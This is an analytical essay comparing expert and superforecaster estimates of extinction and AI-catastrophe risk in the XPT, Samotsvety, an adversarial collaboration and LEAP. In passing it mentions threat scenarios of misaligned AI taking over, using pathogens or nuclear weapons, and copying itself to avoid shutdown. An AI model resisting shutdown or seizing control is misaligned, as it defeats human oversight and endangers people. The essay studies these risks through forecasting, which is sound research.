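No study has checked 25-year forecasts by people chosen for their short-run accuracy. ACE began only in 2011, so no one can do this before the late 2030s. Sarma and colleagues call the use of track records on long-horizon questions an open problem. They recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away to learn which kinds of forecaster predict AI best.

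The nearest substitute is the economist David Rhys Bernard's study of development programmes, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cited in favour of superforecasters. Bernard asked people to estimate the programmes' effects at points several years after they began. According to Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, he wanted to compare domain experts with people who had good records on forecasting platforms. Randomised trials had already measured the effects, so he could score forecasts about year five or later immediately.

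The experienced forecasters beat academics on the main measure of accuracy, partly because they were better calibrated, but neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Recruitment was harder than expected, and Bernard told Manifund that $50 an hour was too little for many forecasters and that $100 would have been better.

This is compatible with the proliferation result. The generalists who lost to proliferation experts were educated people with no known forecasting record, while Bernard's had one. Bernard's participants also estimated the effects of programmes that had already run, in a field with many similar trials to learn from, and did not have to foresee wars or inventions.

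Tetlock and colleagues suggest a follow-up tournament for 2024 to 2049, partly to test whether a checklist of causes could turn generalists into instant experts on subjects like proliferation. If the organisers also invited superforecasters, they could compare the value of subject knowledge with that of a forecasting track record on the same 25-year questions, but the full results would not be available until 2049.

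## How much does the choice of panel change the risk estimate, and why?

The choice of panel makes a large difference to the risk estimate, and anyone who needs an estimate of extinction risk now has to choose without waiting for the results of a tournament that ends in 2049. The median expert in the XPT gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. A later project chose people for their opinions about AI, and its two groups ended with estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of either gap. The groups disagree mainly about what will happen once AI is much more capable, and months of debate hardly changed their disagreement.

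### The XPT's estimates for 2100

The XPT's organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives each group's median.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Which experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | All fields | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | All fields | 1% |
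| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | AI only | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | AI only | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | Nuclear only | 0.07% |

Readers can easily confuse the figures for all experts with those for AI experts. Karger once told Rodriguez and Harris that AI experts had put extinction from AI at 6% and superforecasters at 1%, but those are the final figures from all experts and from superforecasters for extinction from any cause.

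The experts' estimate for AI extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', but only 2.6 percentage points higher. Multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake gives an expected death toll about eight times larger with the experts' figure. A government that wants to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5% will care more that the experts' estimate of that chance, 12%, is over the limit while the superforecasters' estimate, 2.13%, is under it. The ratio also depends on the date. For AI extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a 200-fold difference between two very small numbers.

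The two groups agreed more on priorities than on probabilities. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how participants would have divided an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a $50 billion budget in a world that was spending nothing on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk in their final division of the $50 billion.

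### Sampling error and the Unjournal's evaluation

Chance differences in who signed up probably don't explain the gap. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement compared the 95% confidence intervals for the groups' medians on total extinction risk. The top of the interval was only about twice the bottom for superforecasters and about three times the bottom for most experts. Another reader pointed out that these intervals apply to the group's median and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. Another 89 similar superforecasters would probably have given a median close to 1%, but that estimate could still be inaccurate.

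The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the XPT report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It later used an AI model, Claude, to check whether the 2025 journal article had adopted the evaluators' suggestions. In Claude's assessment, some changes might reflect their comments, but Karger and his co-authors had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might be wrong, and invited Karger and his co-authors to respond.

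More statistical work would give a better estimate of how much the medians might vary from sample to sample, but it could not show what experts outside the XPT's convenience sample think.

### Combining the two groups

An organiser who wants a single figure could take the simple average of the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%, which is 3.5%. Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds. The odds are 0.06/0.94, or 0.064, for the experts and 0.01/0.99, or 0.010, for the superforecasters. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 0.025, or a probability of about 2.5%. The result is lower because this method works with ratios, so moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 3% to 6%.

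The organiser must also decide how much weight to give each group. Weighting the two medians by headcount gives 3.4% with the original 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, but 2.8% with the 39 experts and 72 superforecasters who stayed to the end. People leaving would have lowered the estimate by about a fifth even if nobody had changed their mind.

A pooled median, the middle value when everyone's forecasts are put in one list, can be even more sensitive to the mix of forecasters. In a panel of 169, it is the 85th lowest forecast. If every expert's forecast were higher than every superforecaster's, replacing nine of 89 superforecasters with experts would move the median from a superforecaster's forecast to an expert's. The groups' real forecasts overlapped, so the change would have been more gradual.

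Choosing within a group can matter as much as choosing between groups. Hadshar gives separate figures for the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. The five AI experts among them gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts and 0.38% for all superforecasters. The 16 superforecasters in that fifth gave a median of 0.088%. Using this screen would have lowered the experts' estimate more than twelvefold, though five people are too few for a reliable median.

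All these methods of combining forecasts produce an estimate between those of the two groups. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the true risk may lie outside that range, since the groups could both be too high or both be too low.

### Where the groups disagree

Both groups gave extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, a chance of about 0.004%, although Karger had thought before the tournament that the experts might be more worried about everything. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so forecasters had a base rate to start from.

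The groups were also fairly close on AI's abilities. Experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The organisers found little difference in short-run forecasts between the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third.

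The groups were much further apart on the economic effects of AI. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%. The choice of panel can therefore change the estimate a great deal even on questions that aren't about danger.

A survey after the tournament helps separate disagreement about when AI will arrive from disagreement about what it will do. Participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. If the groups had disagreed only about when AGI would arrive, this assumption should have brought their estimates together. Among respondents, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The ratio between them fell only from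 about nine to six, so most of the disagreement must have been about what happens after AGI arrives. The comparison is rough because the survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Karger suggests that some people may see the world as generally fragile and others as resilient. Or some may expect AI to make pandemics and nuclear war more likely. In either case, recruiting people because they worry about one risk will probably raise the panel's estimates of the others too.

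### The arguments for each group

The first argument for using superforecasters is their record of scored forecasts, which most experts lack. Superforecasters also tend to start from how often similar events have happened. Sceptical teams in the XPT noted that past forecasts of advanced AI had been poor, that killing people in remote places would be very hard, and that humans would defend themselves. Karger remembers an expert who justified a forecast by citing *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

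People who favour the experts answer that this record comes from short-range questions, and Karger says there is very little research on whether anyone forecasts accurately at very low probabilities. Telling a true risk of 0.38% from one of 3% would take many comparable events. If 100 independent events each had a 3% chance, the probability that none happened would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰), compared with about 68% if each had a 0.38% chance. A set of 100 such events could therefore provide useful evidence, but human extinction by 2100 is only one event.

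A past frequency also depends on which past events a forecaster treats as similar. Sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried experts start from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Forecasting skill does not settle which comparison suits AI.

#### Do worried people become experts?

Superforecasters' defenders also suspect that people study existential risk because they already fear it. This could raise a field's estimates even if everyone in it is honest and careful. Suppose 300 people look into a risk, and 100 estimate it at 0.1%, 100 at 1% and 100 at 10%. Those who are more worried are more likely to make it their career, so 2 people from the first group do, along with 10 from the second and 40 from the third. The median estimate is 1% among all 300 people but 10% among the 52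 specialists.

The example shows that agreement among specialists is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of those who disagreed went to work on something else. The specialists could still be right. If the true risk is 10%, the people who took the job were the ones who read the evidence correctly.

The XPT offers some evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion, that its experts repeated the effective altruism movement's standard figures. In *The Precipice*, a well-known book in that movement, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120 at 0.1%. A reader of the XPT announcement noted that the nuclear experts' estimate for extinction was over five times higher, even though extinction is a narrower outcome. But there were only about a dozen nuclear experts, and specialists can overestimate their own field's risk without repeating anyone else's figures.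 Self-selection also affected the superforecasters, a few of whom refused to join because they thought the risks were negligible.

#### Knowledge of mechanisms

The argument for including experts is that they know how a catastrophe could happen. XPT teams that gave higher estimates described AI systems using engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and noted that such a system might need to succeed only once. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that if AI is changing very fast, people at the frontier may understand things that a good general forecaster misses.

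The experts' smaller errors on AI benchmarks support this. Superforecasters also expected the largest AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while experts expected about $65 million. Before the end of 2024, Karger thought that both forecasts would be too low and that the superforecasters' would be further off.

A defender of the superforecasters could reply that knowing how fast AI will improve is different from knowing whether it will kill people. Karger did not think that experts who disagreed about the cost of training runs disagreed much about risk. A catastrophe also depends on regulation, military decisions and how companies use AI, and a machine-learning researcher may have no special knowledge of these.

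Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting what other participants would say, but Hadshar reports that this advantage came entirely from predicting fellow superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may already know one another's opinions. That would weaken the advantage as another argument for superforecasters.

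### Forecasters with good records and high estimates

Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety is a private forecasting group that became known for its record on CSET Foretell. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) taking over by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The figure combines 11 forecasts by averaging their log odds after dropping the highest and the lowest. The individual forecasts ran from 3% to 91.5%, so even the lowest was above the XPT superforecasters' median of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe.

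Timing does not explain the difference, because Samotsvety published its forecasts in September 2022, while the XPT was still running. Differences between the questions explain some of it. An AI takeover that left most people alive would not count as a catastrophe or extinction in the XPT. The most comparable questions are those in which both projects told forecasters to assume AGI by 2070, using similar definitions.

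| Group | Outcome, assuming AGI by 2070 | Median or combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2200 | 3% |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2200 | 7% |
| Samotsvety, members not already highly engaged in effective altruism | Existential catastrophe from AI | 23% |
| Samotsvety, all members | Existential catastrophe from AI | 38% |

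Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction, and Samotsvety's question had no end date. One commenter on a later study estimated that AI is about a fifth as likely to cause extinction as to cause an extremely bad outcome of any kind. Applying that ratio to Samotsvety's 23% would give 4.6%, not far above the superforecasters' 3% for 2200. But the ratio is one person's estimate, and applying it to the full group's 38% would give 7.6%, more than twice the superforecasters' figure.

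Ties to effective altruism may also affect the estimate. The founders invited people with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, but found some through social connections, which brought in more effective altruists. On the takeover question, the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined gave 14%, against 25% for the whole group. The difference is suggestive, but one person can easily shift a median or average of five forecasts, and several of the five had become more involved in the movement since joining.

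Samotsvety's members had also studied the subject. Most had at least read a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems that seek power threaten humanity, and they discussed it section by section over several weeks. About five had some expertise in AI. The member who ran the survey had expected them to be very sceptical, but almost all gave at least a 5% chance that such systems would disempower humanity by 2070. Studying the subject may have corrected a mistake that other good forecasters were making, or spending weeks on one worrying report, in a group with many effective altruists, may have raised everyone's estimates.

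Forecasters with good records can therefore hold very different views on AI risk. A few of Samotsvety's members are themselves superforecasters, so an organiser who selects only for accuracy could end up with either estimate.

### Why months of debate changed so little

Panel choice still made a large difference after discussion in the XPT, which paid participants to persuade one another. AI experts first privately estimated a 6% chance of AI extinction by 2100, and superforecasters estimated 0.5%. By the end, the estimates were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger hesitates to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion, because the news changed during those months and participants who talked to one another did not give independent forecasts.

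*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) calls it puzzling that rational people with money at stake did not converge after exchanging millions of words. Someone who treats another careful person's forecast as evidence should move towards it. A superforecaster who averaged the log odds of their own 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, weighting them equally, would have moved to about 1.1%.

In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. They report in support that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a less critical explanation. A flat line and an exponential curve look much the same at first, so people who expect very different futures can agree about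 next year without inconsistency.

Participants offered practical explanations. One thought that experts were biased towards high estimates and superforecasters towards low ones, and that starting in separate teams had encouraged stubborn loyalty. Another had never changed their mind in a comment thread where people replied at different times, and had wanted to arrange calls.

#### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

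In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Karger and others tested whether closer discussion, limited to AI, would do better. They described the study in a 2024 report and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics about AI risk (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 domain experts chosen because they were worried about it.

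The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

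Even the worried group's small shift was only partly due to the discussion. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and the sceptics put in 80 hours of work, so neither misunderstanding nor a lack of effort by the sceptics explains why they still disagreed. The sceptics barely changed their estimates after those 80 hours, which also makes it less likely that Samotsvety's estimates were high simply because its members had studied the arguments, although these sceptics had been picked for their low estimates.

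The participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Panel organisers therefore probably can't rely on events before 2030 to settle the dispute.

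The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome from AI and the worried experts 40%. They agreed more partly because this question was broader, counting very low human well-being and the loss of half the population as well as extinction. But their timetables were very different. The median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

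"Sceptic" can therefore be a misleading label. One member of that group wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The results also show how much an organiser can influence the estimate by recruiting forecasters for their opinions. Because the groups are so far apart, the choice of averaging formula changes the answer about sixfold. The simple average of their final medians is about 10%, but averaging the log odds gives 1.7%.

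### Why LEAP's groups mostly agree

LEAP also compares experts with superforecasters, but Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed in its first three waves, with experts expecting slightly more progress. That agreement is between typical members of each group, and individual experts often disagreed. A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to earn less than 10%. Across LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Two panels of ten experts could therefore give very different answers, even when the large groups have similar medians.

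The most likely reason LEAP's groups agree and the XPT's did not is that they were asked different questions. LEAP's first three waves covered AI progress, science and adoption, mostly up to 2030 or 2040, and did not ask about extinction. The XPT's participants gave similar forecasts of AI's abilities but very different forecasts of extinction, so the same people can agree or disagree depending on what an organiser asks.

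Timing may also have contributed. The XPT ended a month before ChatGPT was released, and LEAP began in 2025, after superforecasters had seen three more years of rapid AI progress. That could have brought their forecasts of AI's abilities closer to the experts'. It didn't necessarily change their views on catastrophe, since the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration still gave very low estimates after GPT-4 was released.

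Recruitment also differed, but it probably explains little of the agreement on LEAP's early questions, because giving less weight to experts with ties to effective altruism hardly changed those results. Samotsvety's figures suggest that recruitment could matter more for questions about catastrophe. LEAP's ninth wave asked about an AI catastrophe, so it is the wave to compare with the XPT on this point.
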